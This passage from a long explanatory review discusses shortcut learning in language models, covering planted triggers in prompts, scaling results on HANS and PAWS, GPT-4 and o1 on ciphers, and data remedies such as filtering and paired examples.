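The biased data added about five points to the bias in fine-tuning, and the biased prompts added less than one. For mentions of food in one set of restaurant reviews, the bias rose from 0.7 to 14.9 points in fine-tuning and from 0.7 to 3.2 in prompting. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a few examples are not enough to form a strong link between a concept and a label. The fine-tuned and prompted models are very different, so the difference in method may not explain the whole gap. But Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which is much larger than DistilBERT, and reported similar patterns.

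This somewhat supports Schwartz and Stanovsky's recommendation, but GPT-3.5 still showed an average bias of 3.6 points when the examples were balanced. For mentions of style in shoe reviews, the bias was 11.6 points with balanced prompts and 12.6 with biased ones, so nearly all of it must have come from something other than the correlation in the prompt.

The model may have learned a shortcut in training, or positive reviews that mention style may be easier to recognise as positive than other positive reviews. The measure can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares different reviews. Distinguishing them would require adding or removing the mention of style in the same review.

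### A trigger in the prompt

Prompts can have larger effects when the planted clue is more conspicuous. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four examples of a classification task, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". They added a trigger to the end of the examples with one of the labels. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." A model could fit the examples by judging sentiment or by looking for the trigger.

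To find out whether the model was judging sentiment or following the trigger, they built an "anti-shortcut" test by adding the trigger to texts with the other label. For example, a trigger paired with "positive" in the prompt now appeared at the end of negative reviews. A model that follows the trigger will get these reviews wrong, while one that judges sentiment should be unaffected.

Accuracy fell for every model on every dataset. GPT-2 large, a 2019 model, fell from 63% to 22% on one set of film reviews when the trigger was a word. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the trigger was leading the model to the wrong answer. OPT-13B, a stronger model from 2022, fell from 96% to 62% on another set when the trigger was a sentence.

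Tang and colleagues checked that the trigger wasn't simply confusing the models. Accuracy changed by less than five points in nearly every case when the trigger was only in the prompt, and by less than four when it was only in the test texts. Accuracy fell sharply only when the trigger was in both, as expected if the models were picking up the link between trigger and label.

Besides odd sentences, models also used writing style as a clue when the examples with one label were in Shakespearean or biblical English. Choosing examples that worked better on ordinary reviews did not reduce the effect of these clues, but the effect was smaller with eight examples than with two. That is surprising if the models were simply learning the planted correlation, since each additional pair of examples fitted it too.

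### Did larger models follow the trigger more?

Tang and colleagues also report that larger models were more likely to use the shortcut, but their results only partly support this. The table shows how many percentage points OPT models of four sizes lost, averaged over four datasets. The last column shows the results for one of these datasets, a set of product reviews called CR.

| Model | Average loss, word trigger | Average loss, sentence trigger | Loss on CR, sentence trigger |
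|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 8.8 | 29.6 | 49.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.4 | 30.9 | 58.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 9.4 | 29.5 | 49.2 |
| OPT-13B | 18.9 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

With the word trigger, the largest model lost about twice as much accuracy as any other model, but the three smaller models show no steady trend. With the sentence trigger, the average losses are nearly the same across model sizes. On CR, the largest model lost the least accuracy.

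The comparison between two GPT-2 models is hard to interpret because the smaller one could barely do the task, scoring between 50% and 52% on ordinary reviews. A word trigger lowered its score by only about one point on average, compared with 34 for GPT-2 large. This small drop doesn't show that the smaller model relied less on shortcuts, because it could still follow a trigger. On CR, the sentence trigger lowered its score from 52% to 10%.

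Tang and colleagues say that the trend also holds for extracting information, such as the name of a film's director, but on that task OPT-13B lost less accuracy than OPT-1.3B on both datasets and with both kinds of trigger. The safest conclusion is that making these models larger did not reliably protect them from shortcuts, though the study doesn't establish that it made them worse.

### Where a prompted model's shortcut comes from

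Tang and colleagues planted their correlation in the prompt, but the bias that remained with balanced prompts in the GPT-3.5 experiment must have a different cause. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, call the first kind of shortcut "acquired", meaning that the model learns it from the examples in its prompt, and the second "instinctive", meaning a preference that the model has whatever the examples are.

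Many of models' built-in preferences are simple, such as favouring certain answer words or the first or last option in a list. Removing the colon from "Passage: text" can also noticeably change a model's accuracy. Reliance on familiar facts is more serious. Asked to extract the relationship in the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99", a model may answer that Gates is the founder of Microsoft. That is true, but the sentence only supports the answer that he is a visitor.

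Instinctive shortcuts can come from two stages of training. Pretraining teaches a model which words and facts often occur together. Post-training can add other tendencies, such as writing longer answers or linking a type of instruction to a type of task. Song and colleagues list both pretraining and instruction tuning as causes, but note that there is still little research on instruction tuning. Shortcuts in prompting can therefore come from pretraining, post-training or the prompt itself, and these sources call for different tests and remedies.

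| Source | How to test for it | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A correlation in the prompt | Balance the examples and see whether the effect disappears | Use different examples |
| A habit from pretraining | Look for the effect in the model before post-training | Change the pretraining data, or correct the habit in later training |
| A habit from post-training | Compare the model before and after post-training | Change the post-training data or method |

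The sources can also interact. Song and colleagues suggest that a model may pick up a shortcut from its prompt more easily if it already has a preference in that direction. Many experiments cannot separate the last two sources. For example, GPT-3.5 had been through both stages of training, and Zhou and colleagues did not compare it with an earlier version.

Schwartz and Stanovsky propose moving from fine-tuning to prompting, which gives the model one less opportunity to learn the artifacts of a particular dataset. But this doesn't remove shortcuts the model has already learned, and worked examples in the prompt can introduce new correlations. A prompt with no examples avoids these, but makes the model depend even more on what it learned in training.

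### Irrelevant prompts that raise scores

Recent work on irrelevant prompts might look like evidence of a fourth source. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions that are unrelated to a task but improve a model's accuracy on it. They had one language model write 24 candidate prompts and rejected any that contained telltale words, such as "calculate" for maths problems. They tried the rest on sample questions, kept the best five and had the language model write 24 variations on them. After three rounds, they chose the best prompt and tested it on new questions.

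They compared these prompts with seven standard ones, such as instructions to plan the solution or reread the question, and with PromptWizard, a method that searches for prompts that do describe the task. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Model | Best standard prompt | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
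| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

The irrelevant prompts beat the best standard prompt only in the two larger models. Batorski and colleagues also selected the irrelevant prompts for their scores on each benchmark but did not tune the standard prompts, which favours the irrelevant ones. PromptWizard is the fairer comparison. The irrelevant prompts clearly beat it in three of the four models and came within half a point of it in the other.

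This result is strange, but it isn't a shortcut in the sense used so far. The same prompt comes before every question in a benchmark, so it contains no clue about whether the answer to a particular question is A or B and can only change how the model goes about answering.

A prompt may work partly by specifying the format of the answer. OLMo-3-7B scored 14% on school maths problems with a prompt that the search had found using medical multiple-choice questions, compared with 90% using the prompt found for the maths problems. A model that has to write a number would do badly with a prompt suited to choosing a letter. On one set of hard science questions, the largest model did as well with prompts made mostly of meaningless characters, with just enough English to specify the form of the answer, as it did with readable irrelevant prompts (55% and 54%).

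Batorski and colleagues took some care to rule out such explanations. When they steered models towards particular outputs, for example, they required the same "Final Answer:" marker in the direct instructions used for comparison. But their results are better evidence that accuracy depends on details of the prompt than that models solve the questions by spurious means. The results also make a model's benchmark score harder to determine, since a meaningless change in the prompt can move it by several points.

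### Is it a mistake to follow a consistent pattern?

Tang and colleagues treat following the trigger as a failure. Yet every example in a typical prompt of theirs fitted two rules, one about sentiment and one about the trigger. Suppose someone starts with some idea of how likely each rule is and then sees the examples. Both rules predict all the labels correctly, so the examples don't favour either one:

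P(trigger rule | examples) / P(sentiment rule | examples) = P(trigger rule) / P(sentiment rule).

The ratio on the right is what the person believed before seeing the examples. Whether it is reasonable to follow the trigger depends on that belief and on anything else in the prompt that indicates the task. If the labels are reliable, a single negative review containing the trigger among the examples would show that the trigger does not determine the label.

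For film reviews, the prior should strongly favour sentiment. The labels in Tang and colleagues' prompts were words such as "positive" and "negative", which would be odd names for the presence or absence of the sentence "This is a shortcut." A competent reader would ignore that sentence, so relying on it seems to be a mistake.

In their test on extracting names, by contrast, they put "##" on both sides of the director's name in the examples. In the test sentences, they put it around an actor's name instead and counted the actor as a wrong answer. Many people would conclude from the examples that "##" marks the text to copy, so a model that copied the marked name would be following a sensible reading of its prompt.

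In another of their experiments, only one of the eight examples contained the trigger, yet accuracy fell by more than when four examples contained it. This is harder to justify, because the other examples with the same label lacked the trigger. It could therefore explain only one of the eight labels, whereas the sentiment rule explained them all. The models may have copied the label of the one example that shared a conspicuous sentence with the test text, which is a cruder strategy than inferring a rule.

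When the examples fit more than one rule, a model's choice also reflects its training. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Si and others, which found that language models are clearly biased toward some features over others in such cases. This bias plays the role of the prior in the equation.

Training can change that preference, at least in small models. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer trained to classify pictures from examples in its input. The pictures showed land birds and water birds, and the background usually matched the bird. In ordinary training, the researchers sampled the final, unlabelled picture in the same way as the examples, so the background helped to predict its label and training favoured using it.

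In a second version, they kept the correlation in the examples but broke it for the picture the model had to classify. They also scrambled the inputs differently each time, so that the model had to learn from the examples instead of memorising the task. This model learned that a pattern in the examples might not hold for the next picture. When the background was easy to detect, it did much better than the ordinary model on birds with an unusual background.

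A model trained in this way on one task failed on new tasks that had other spurious features. Training on a wide variety of artificial tasks helped, but the model still had trouble when the new task was very different and the spurious feature was strong. Harutyunyan and colleagues worked with images and a model of only 80 million weights, so their method may not work for large language models.

Their experiment suggests why language models follow patterns in prompts so readily. In most documents, a pattern that has held for several lines will also hold for the next one. A model that learns to predict text should therefore expect the pattern to continue, but it doesn't learn from that training when a user would want it to stop following the pattern.

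## Do larger models and longer reasoning remove shortcuts?

Larger models and longer reasoning usually reduce the errors that known shortcuts cause, but there is little evidence that either stops models from relying on shortcuts. When a larger model scores higher on a test of one known shortcut, such as HANS, it may only be making fewer errors of that kind, it may have replaced the shortcut with a subtler one that the test doesn't cover, or it may have stopped relying on spurious correlations altogether.

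Developers can give a model more weights, more pretraining text, or more computation while it answers.

### More weights and better HANS scores

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a type of regression, that there is a trade-off between avoiding a spurious feature and predicting well on data like the training data. So although a larger network can represent more complicated rules and should need crude ones less, extra weights alone don't lead it to drop a spurious feature that still improves its predictions.

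*Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) fine-tuned models of different sizes on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, where a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

| Model | Weights | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 67.4% | 50.0% |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 84.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 86.5% | 77.8% |
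| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.0% | 82.1% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 84.2% | 69.2% |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, accuracy on MultiNLI rose by nearly 13 points, but accuracy on HANS stayed close to 50%. Only the larger models did much better on HANS. The exception was ALBERT-base, which matched BERT-base with a tenth of the weights. It reuses the same weights in every layer, so it does far more computation than a typical model with that many weights.

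The training software also made a large difference. BERT-base scored 54% on HANS with a standard training program and 69% with one that Bhargava and colleagues wrote. That gap is wider than the one between BERT-base and BERT-large in the table, so HANS scores from different studies are hard to compare.

Bhargava and colleagues also found signs of the old tendency in models that did fairly well on HANS. They took training examples on which BERT-base and RoBERTa-base had low confidence and inserted random characters into 30% of the content words. The misspellings reduced the word overlap between the two sentences in each example, so a model that relied on overlap should have answered "entailment" less often. Instead, accuracy on entailment examples rose by 18 points for BERT and 12 for RoBERTa, while accuracy on contradictions fell by 29 points for BERT and 8 for RoBERTa.

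The results suggest that the misspellings hid the subtler evidence and the models relied on whatever overlap remained. The models had already trained on these examples four times, so the misspellings may also have disrupted some memorised answers. That could explain the fall on contradictions but not the rise on entailment. Whatever the cause, the models tended to answer "entailment" when they were uncertain.

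### When a larger network does worse

Extra parameters also let a network memorise more examples, which can increase its reliance on a shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this in image classifiers in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). One task was to decide whether a person in a photo had blond hair, and very few of the blond people in the training photos were men. The researchers divided the photos into four groups by hair colour and gender, and gave each group the same total weight in the loss so that the blond men counted as much as any larger group.

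The smallest network was wrong on 25.6% of the photos in the group where it did worst. Networks large enough to fit every training photo had a lower average error, but they were wrong on more than 60% of the photos in their worst group, blond men.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how many examples a network has to memorise. The explanation is easiest to follow in their simulated data, which have 3,000 training examples and a shortcut that is right for 90% of them. The intended clue consists of 100 noisy numbers. Each is the label (1 or −1) plus noise with a variance of 100, so their average is the label plus noise with a variance of 1. Even the best classifier that uses only these numbers would be wrong about 16% of the time. A large network can fit all the training examples in two ways:

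- It can use the shortcut and memorise the exceptions, which number 0.10 × 3,000 = 300.
- It can use the intended clue and memorise the examples where the noise is misleading, which number about 0.16 × 3,000 = 480.

Large networks relied on the shortcut, which required less memorising, and their error on the worst group levelled off at around 55%. A small network couldn't memorise the 300 examples that the shortcut got wrong, so the extra weight on the rare groups pushed it towards the intended clue. The best small network had an error of 28.5% on its worst group. When the shortcut was right only half the time, relying on it would have meant memorising 1,500 exceptions, and the larger networks did better than the small ones.

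This result depends on the extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues found that without it, networks of every size did badly on the rare groups. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reports that under ordinary training, which weights all examples equally, larger networks did no worse on the rare groups. Larger pretrained models did better on these groups in MultiNLI and a set of bird pictures. Networks trained from scratch did not improve as they grew, which suggests that pretraining was part of the reason why the pretrained models did.

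Ordinary training is the more relevant case for language models, because developers rarely know which examples contradict a shortcut. A model can become more accurate on the rare groups without relying less on the shortcut. *AGRO* (2022) reports that larger models and better pretraining raised average accuracy and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, but the gap between the two did not change. One would expect this result if the larger models were better at the task in general but used the shortcut as much as before.

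### What pretraining adds

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that pretraining had a limited benefit against shortcuts. They fine-tuned models on two tasks and tested each model on examples that contradict a shortcut. A larger benefit was plausible because pretraining exposes a model to much more varied language than any fine-tuning dataset, which might teach it that shared words don't guarantee shared meaning.

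The two tests were HANS and PAWS. In PAWS, a model must judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The question pairs share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning, as with "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The training data for this task came from Quora, where pairs with the same words usually mean the same thing.

| Model | Pretraining text | HANS | PAWS |
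|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, not pretrained | none | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Larger models and models pretrained on more text were more accurate on HANS, but no pretrained model did much better on PAWS than the one without pretraining.

Tu and colleagues attribute the HANS results to a few exceptions in the fine-tuning data. MultiNLI has 727 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the hypothesis doesn't follow. McCoy and colleagues counted only 261 when they built HANS, so the two groups must have used different criteria. To test the explanation, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those whose sentences shared the most words.

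Once 6.4% of the training data, about 25,000 pairs, had been removed, most pretrained models did no better on HANS than guessing, though RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect. The removed pairs far outnumbered the 727 clear exceptions, so the models were also learning from many pairs with partial overlap.

Pretraining therefore let these models learn more from the exceptions in the fine-tuning data, rather than giving them a general resistance to the shortcut. Learning from the exceptions also took more training. BERT-base stopped improving on the ordinary tests after about three passes through the training data, but it kept improving on HANS and PAWS until about the tenth. Stopping when the ordinary score levelled off would have produced a model that relied more on the shortcut.

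The same explanation may apply to PAWS. The Quora data contain 247 clear exceptions, and the pattern is harder to learn. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on examples from each test, the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS, even with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences have more complicated grammar and average about 21 words, compared with about nine for the templated HANS sentences.

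*Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) reports a more pessimistic result, though for models of images and text rather than language models. The models were pretrained contrastively, meaning they learned which descriptions go with which pictures. With few or no labelled examples, they did no better than ordinary classifiers on data that broke a spurious correlation. More pretraining data or a larger model made no difference.

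The models could identify the spurious feature accurately, so an inability to distinguish it from the rest of the picture does not explain their failure. In a simplified theoretical model, Setlur and colleagues show that simplicity bias leads contrastive pretraining to favour such features. Their result also fits Tu and colleagues' explanation, since a model with few or no labelled examples has few or no exceptions to learn from. The result does not show whether learning to predict the next word has the same effect.

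### Do larger models learn subtler shortcuts?

A model that represents language in more detail might also notice clues that a smaller model misses. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* by planting seven kinds of clue in the data used to fine-tune BERT and three Llama models. The simplest was the word "honestly". They added it to every five-star Yelp review, 75% of four-star reviews, and so on down to none of the one-star reviews.

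Other clues were harder to spot. In some datasets, reviews with high ratings tended to name a country and those with low ratings a city, and the test reviews named places that were not in the training data. In others, the clue was formal language or an imitation of Shakespeare. In a set of beer reviews, the model had to predict the rating for how the beer felt in the mouth, and the clue was the reviewer's opinion of its smell.

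Zhou and colleagues tested each model on reviews with the same pattern as in training and on reviews where the pattern was reversed or scrambled. The table shows how many points of macro F1 each model lost on the second set compared with the first. Macro F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that counts every class equally. The last row averages all 12 combinations of clue and dataset.

| Planted clue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
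|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" (Yelp) | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Country or city (Yelp) | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Formal or casual language (Yelp) | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Opinion of the smell (beer) | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |
| Average of all 12 | 32.7 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 15.2 |

On average, the Llama models lost at most half as many points as BERT, but the smallest of the three lost the least. Llama 2 13B lost 56 points when the clue was the word "honestly", far more than BERT did. It also scored 21 points higher than Llama 2 7B when the pattern held, so it may have learned the training data more thoroughly, including the clue. Differences in how well each model fitted the training data make it hard to isolate the effect of size.

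Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more vulnerable to subtle shortcuts because they capture subtle features better. Llama 3 8B lost more points than Llama 2 7B when the clue was an author's style or the smell of a beer. But BERT lost more than ten points with every clue in the study, including these two. The study found no shortcut that only the larger models could use, so the idea that scale leads to subtler shortcuts remains a plausible guess.

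Larger models aren't consistently better across a wider range of sizes either. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* includes an instruction-following task with a planted pattern in 90% of the training examples. The Llama model with 3 billion weights was more accurate than the 70-billion-weight model after two of the three training methods. Prompted models also showed no clear trend with size in the trigger experiments in the previous section.

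### A cipher that is easier when the answer is likely

A model can also use more computation per answer by writing out intermediate steps. The best evidence on whether this helps comes from rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to "a" after "z", so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Decoding it shouldn't involve statistics, because the rule works on any message, whether or not the message makes sense.

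*Embers of Autoregression* tested GPT-4 on decoding three sets of 100 sentences written in a cipher. The prompt explained the cipher and gave an example. The first set contained likely sentences from news articles, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The researchers replaced some of the words to make a less likely set, with sentences such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then shuffled most of the words in those sentences to make a very unlikely set. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly and 13% of the very unlikely ones.

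The paper explains this with Bayes' rule. The probability that a certain sentence is the right answer is proportional to

P(coded message | sentence) × P(sentence).

For someone who applies the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every sentence but one, so the second factor, how likely each sentence is in ordinary text, makes no difference. If a model is uncertain about the cipher, the first factor is above zero for several sentences, and the second affects which one it chooses. The paper claims only that models tend to behave as if they calculated these probabilities.

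In one test, the researchers changed a single word so that the correct answer ended in "a bridge of their owl", but GPT-4 answered "own". Suppose "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" in that position. If the model's decoding favours "owl" by 100 to 1, the overall odds still favour "own" by 10 to 1. If better decoding favours "owl" by 10,000 to 1, the overall odds favour "owl" by 10 to 1. The model would then answer correctly even though its preference for likely text hadn't changed.

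This preference is a shortcut here, but it is useful when the message contains a typing error. BERT and RoBERTa similarly leaned towards "entailment" when misspellings lowered their confidence. In both cases, a model that improves at the task will make fewer errors, but the tendency can reappear on harder examples.

GPT-4 also did much better with common shift ciphers than with rare ones. It decoded 82% of likely sentences when the shift was one letter and 76% when it was three, the shift that Julius Caesar used. When the shift was two letters, it decoded only 2%. A two-letter shift is no harder to apply, but it is much rarer in online text. Similarly, GPT-4 could form a word from the first letters of seven words 76% of the time but from their second letters only 3%.

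### What changed with o1

GPT-4 answered these tests without being asked to reason step by step. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024.

On rot-13, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It did almost as well on the least likely sentences as GPT-4 had done on the most likely ones. Whether the effect of probability shrank depends on the measure. The gap in accuracy between the most and least likely sentences grew from 38 points for GPT-4 to 45 for o1, but the ratio fell from about four to about two.

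The improvement on rare tasks was much clearer. o1 formed words from the first letters of other words 100% of the time and from their second letters 99.9% of the time. On all five types of task that McCoy and colleagues tested, it did about as well on the rare version as on the common one.

The scores were so close to 100% that the tests could no longer detect much of a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. The other test compared the common 13-letter shift cipher with a rare 12-letter one. o1 did about equally well with both when the answer was a likely sentence, but worse with the rare cipher when the answer was less likely.

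The o1 model also typically used more hidden reasoning tokens when the answer was an unlikely sentence. It used far more for second-letter words than for first-letter words, although its accuracy was almost the same, so tasks with scores near 100% can still differ in difficulty.

o1 differed from GPT-4 in its training as well as in its use of intermediate steps, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from longer reasoning. It also describes a model from 2024. Developers have since released much stronger reasoning models, which may do far better on these particular tasks, so o1's scores are not a measure of what reasoning models can do in 2026.

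### When do written steps help?

Writing out steps can replace one hard problem with many easy ones. A model that decodes rot-13 one letter at a time only has to know what each of the 26 letters stands for. The coded letter "y" stands for "l" in any word, so the model can learn this from any rot-13 message in its training data, even if it has never seen a sentence like the one it is decoding.

The steps have to be very reliable, however. If a model decodes each letter correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a 40-letter sentence completely right about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰). At 99.9% per letter, it will succeed about 96% of the time. Writing out the steps also gives the model a chance to notice and correct an error.

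But the chance to revise an answer can bring the shortcut back. A model might correctly decode "owl", then change it to "own" because "owl" looks like a mistake. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1 may have favoured lines of reasoning that led to plausible answers, and may also have favoured likely text while writing the reasoning steps. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, so the researchers couldn't check either explanation. One remedy they propose is to have the model run code, since a program that shifts letters works the same way however odd the sentence is.

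A model also may not use its written steps to produce its answer. In the arithmetic experiments described in the fourth section, small transformers learned to write an intermediate step and then largely ignore it. A model could likewise reach an answer by a shortcut and write a convincing justification for it. Readers would then see sound reasoning whenever the shortcut gave the right answer.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*. They also tested self-consistency, another way to use more computation on an answer, in which a model works through a problem several times and gives the answer it reaches most often. They used a tiny transformer with 3.2 million weights and three artificial tasks. In one task, the model had to decide whether two numbers added up to at least 10, but 70% of the training examples followed a rule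 that checked only whether the first number was at least 5.

Self-consistency raised the model's average accuracy from 68.8% to 69.1% and its robustness score from 19.4 to 23.3. These results come from a far smaller model than any chatbot, and most of its training examples taught the wrong rule. Still, there is reason to expect little benefit in general, because majority voting corrects occasional errors but makes a consistent bias worse. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question five times, each time independently. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 68% of the time. If a shortcut reduces that chance to 20%, the majority will be right only 6% of the time.

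Reinforcement learning might do more, because it changes the model itself. If the training problems include enough cases where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, the model will earn more reward by solving them properly. Exceptions in MultiNLI helped BERT on HANS in much the same way. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, a shortcut that is right on every training problem will get the same reward as sound reasoning, however many steps the model writes.

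## Can better data or training methods remove shortcuts?

Better data and training methods can greatly reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut that someone has identified, but they can't guarantee that no other shortcut remains. Most remedies change which examples a model sees, or how much each one counts, so that the shortcut does little to lower the loss. They differ in what the developer has to know beforehand.

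| Remedy | What it does | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes examples that a chosen model finds easy | A model that uses the shortcuts but lacks the skill |
| Balancing | Adds or removes examples until a feature no longer predicts the label | A list of the features |
| Paired examples | Adds a nearly identical example with a different label | A reliable way to change the label |
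| Group training | Gives more weight to the group with the most errors | The groups, or a good guess at them |

### Filtering, and the models that catch up

Adversarial filtering is attractive because dataset builders don't have to identify the shortcut. They train a model on the task and discard the examples it solves easily. If the model can answer from the word "nobody" alone, they will discard most examples with that clue.

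However, the filter also discards examples that a model gets right for good reasons. For instance, a model may correctly judge that a dog is an animal because it has learned what the words mean. Filtering therefore faces the same dilemma as balancing. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that, taken to the extreme, filtering with a very capable model leaves only examples from which that model can learn nothing.

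They also describe a cycle in which researchers release a filtered dataset on which the best current models do fairly badly. Within a year or two, larger models do well on it, often better than people, and researchers respond with new datasets filtered more aggressively. The table shows the first and later scores on six datasets, all from before 2022.

| Dataset | Task | First baseline | Later model |
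|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | Choose the most plausible continuation | 59% | 86% |
| HellaSWAG | The same, with harder wrong answers | 47% | 93% |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name after reading a news story | 47% | 94% |
| DROP | Answer questions about a passage, often with arithmetic | 47 (F1) | 88 (F1) |
| αNLI | Choose the better explanation of two events | 69% | 92% |
| WinoGrande | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 79% | 90% |

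A higher score on a filtered dataset could mean that the newer model learned the skill or that it learned a subtler shortcut. A filter might remove every example whose label can be guessed from a single word but leave examples whose label can be guessed from a pair of words. If the builders filtered the training and test examples in the same way, a model that learns these pairs will do well on both.

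The starting score is also hard to interpret. A filter selects examples that a particular model gets wrong, so similar models will do badly on them by design. Part of the rise from 47% to 93% may only mean that newer models make different mistakes. To find out what the newer models learned, researchers need a test built in a different way, as HANS was for MultiNLI.

### Changing the label with a small edit

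Paired examples target a shortcut more directly. Schwartz and Stanovsky give the example of VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about pictures. For each question and picture in the original dataset, it adds a second picture for which the same question has a different answer. A model that ignores the picture and answers "Who is wearing glasses?" from the question alone can get at most one of the two right.

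Román Jaimes applied the same idea to SNLI. He selected training examples whose hypotheses contained one of 20 telltale phrases, such as "nobody is". A language model then edited each premise slightly to change the label, leaving the hypothesis the same. In one pair, the edited premise has two boys jumping on a trampoline inside, which turns "The boys are outside" from an entailment into a contradiction. Two prompted language models, including the one that wrote the edits, had to approve each edit.

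He continued training ELECTRA-Small on 14,631 original examples and their edited versions, along with an equal number of ordinary SNLI examples, resampled for each pass through the data. His main measure was consistency, the share of pairs in which the model labels both versions correctly. A model that reads only the hypothesis must score zero, because both versions have the same hypothesis but different labels.

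| Training | Accuracy on ordinary SNLI | Consistency on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Further training on pairs only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Further training on pairs and ordinary examples | 88.4% | 81.0% |

The model trained on the mixture kept nearly all of its ordinary accuracy, so removing a shortcut need not reduce accuracy much. The gain in consistency is harder to interpret because the test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs. In SNLI, every hypothesis with "nobody is" had the label "contradiction", so every edit that reverses the label changes it to "entailment". If the language model's edits have a recognisable style, a model could get both versions right by detecting which premise had been edited. The study doesn't test for this or report results on an independent test such as HANS.

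### The logic puzzles again

In SimpleLogic, a program can compute the right label after any edit, so labelling doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. Vompa and Tammet used paired puzzles to revisit an earlier problem, in which BERT was trained on one kind of puzzle and often failed on another. Their edits nearly removed the correlation between the label and the number of rules, but only reduced the correlation between the label and the number of rules that conclude the query from 0.486 to 0.131.

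They trained small transformers on rules-first puzzles with up to 30 adjectives and up to six steps, then tested them on labels-first puzzles. The standard network had eight layers and about two million weights. Besides adding paired puzzles, they tried other changes, of which two mattered most:

- The network could relate each part of a puzzle to every other part. In most language models, each word can draw only on the words before it.
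- The network learned to write out proofs as well as to answer directly. It could not see the written proof when answering directly, so the proofs could help only by changing the weights that both tasks shared.

Training networks with every combination of changes gave an estimate of each change's average effect. The table shows how many percentage points the paired puzzles added to the accuracy of direct answers on labels-first puzzles.

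| Test puzzles | Network also trained on written steps | Network trained on direct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 adjectives, up to 6 steps | 7.1 | −0.6 |
| Up to 30 adjectives, 7 to 12 steps | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| Up to 60 adjectives, up to 6 steps | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Up to 60 adjectives, 7 to 12 steps | 7.8 | 7.8 |

The gains range from nothing to about nine points. The 7.8-point gain in the bottom right corner is less impressive than it looks, because those networks averaged about 46% without paired puzzles, which is worse than guessing, and only about 54% with them. The pairs seem to have stopped a shortcut from misleading the networks, but not to have given them a method that worked.

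Removing the shortcut could even do harm. Among networks trained only on direct answers, the pairs lowered average accuracy on ordinary rules-first puzzles from about 89% to 62%, and three of the four networks fell nearly to chance. The four also lost an average of about 11 points on the easiest of the four tests that used a variant of the labels-first puzzles. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network that depends entirely on spurious correlations has nothing left to learn from once they are gone. Similarly, in the XOR example, the gradient for the rule was tiny until the network had begun to build it. The written steps appear to have given networks a way to start learning. With them, the pairs barely changed accuracy on short rules-first puzzles.

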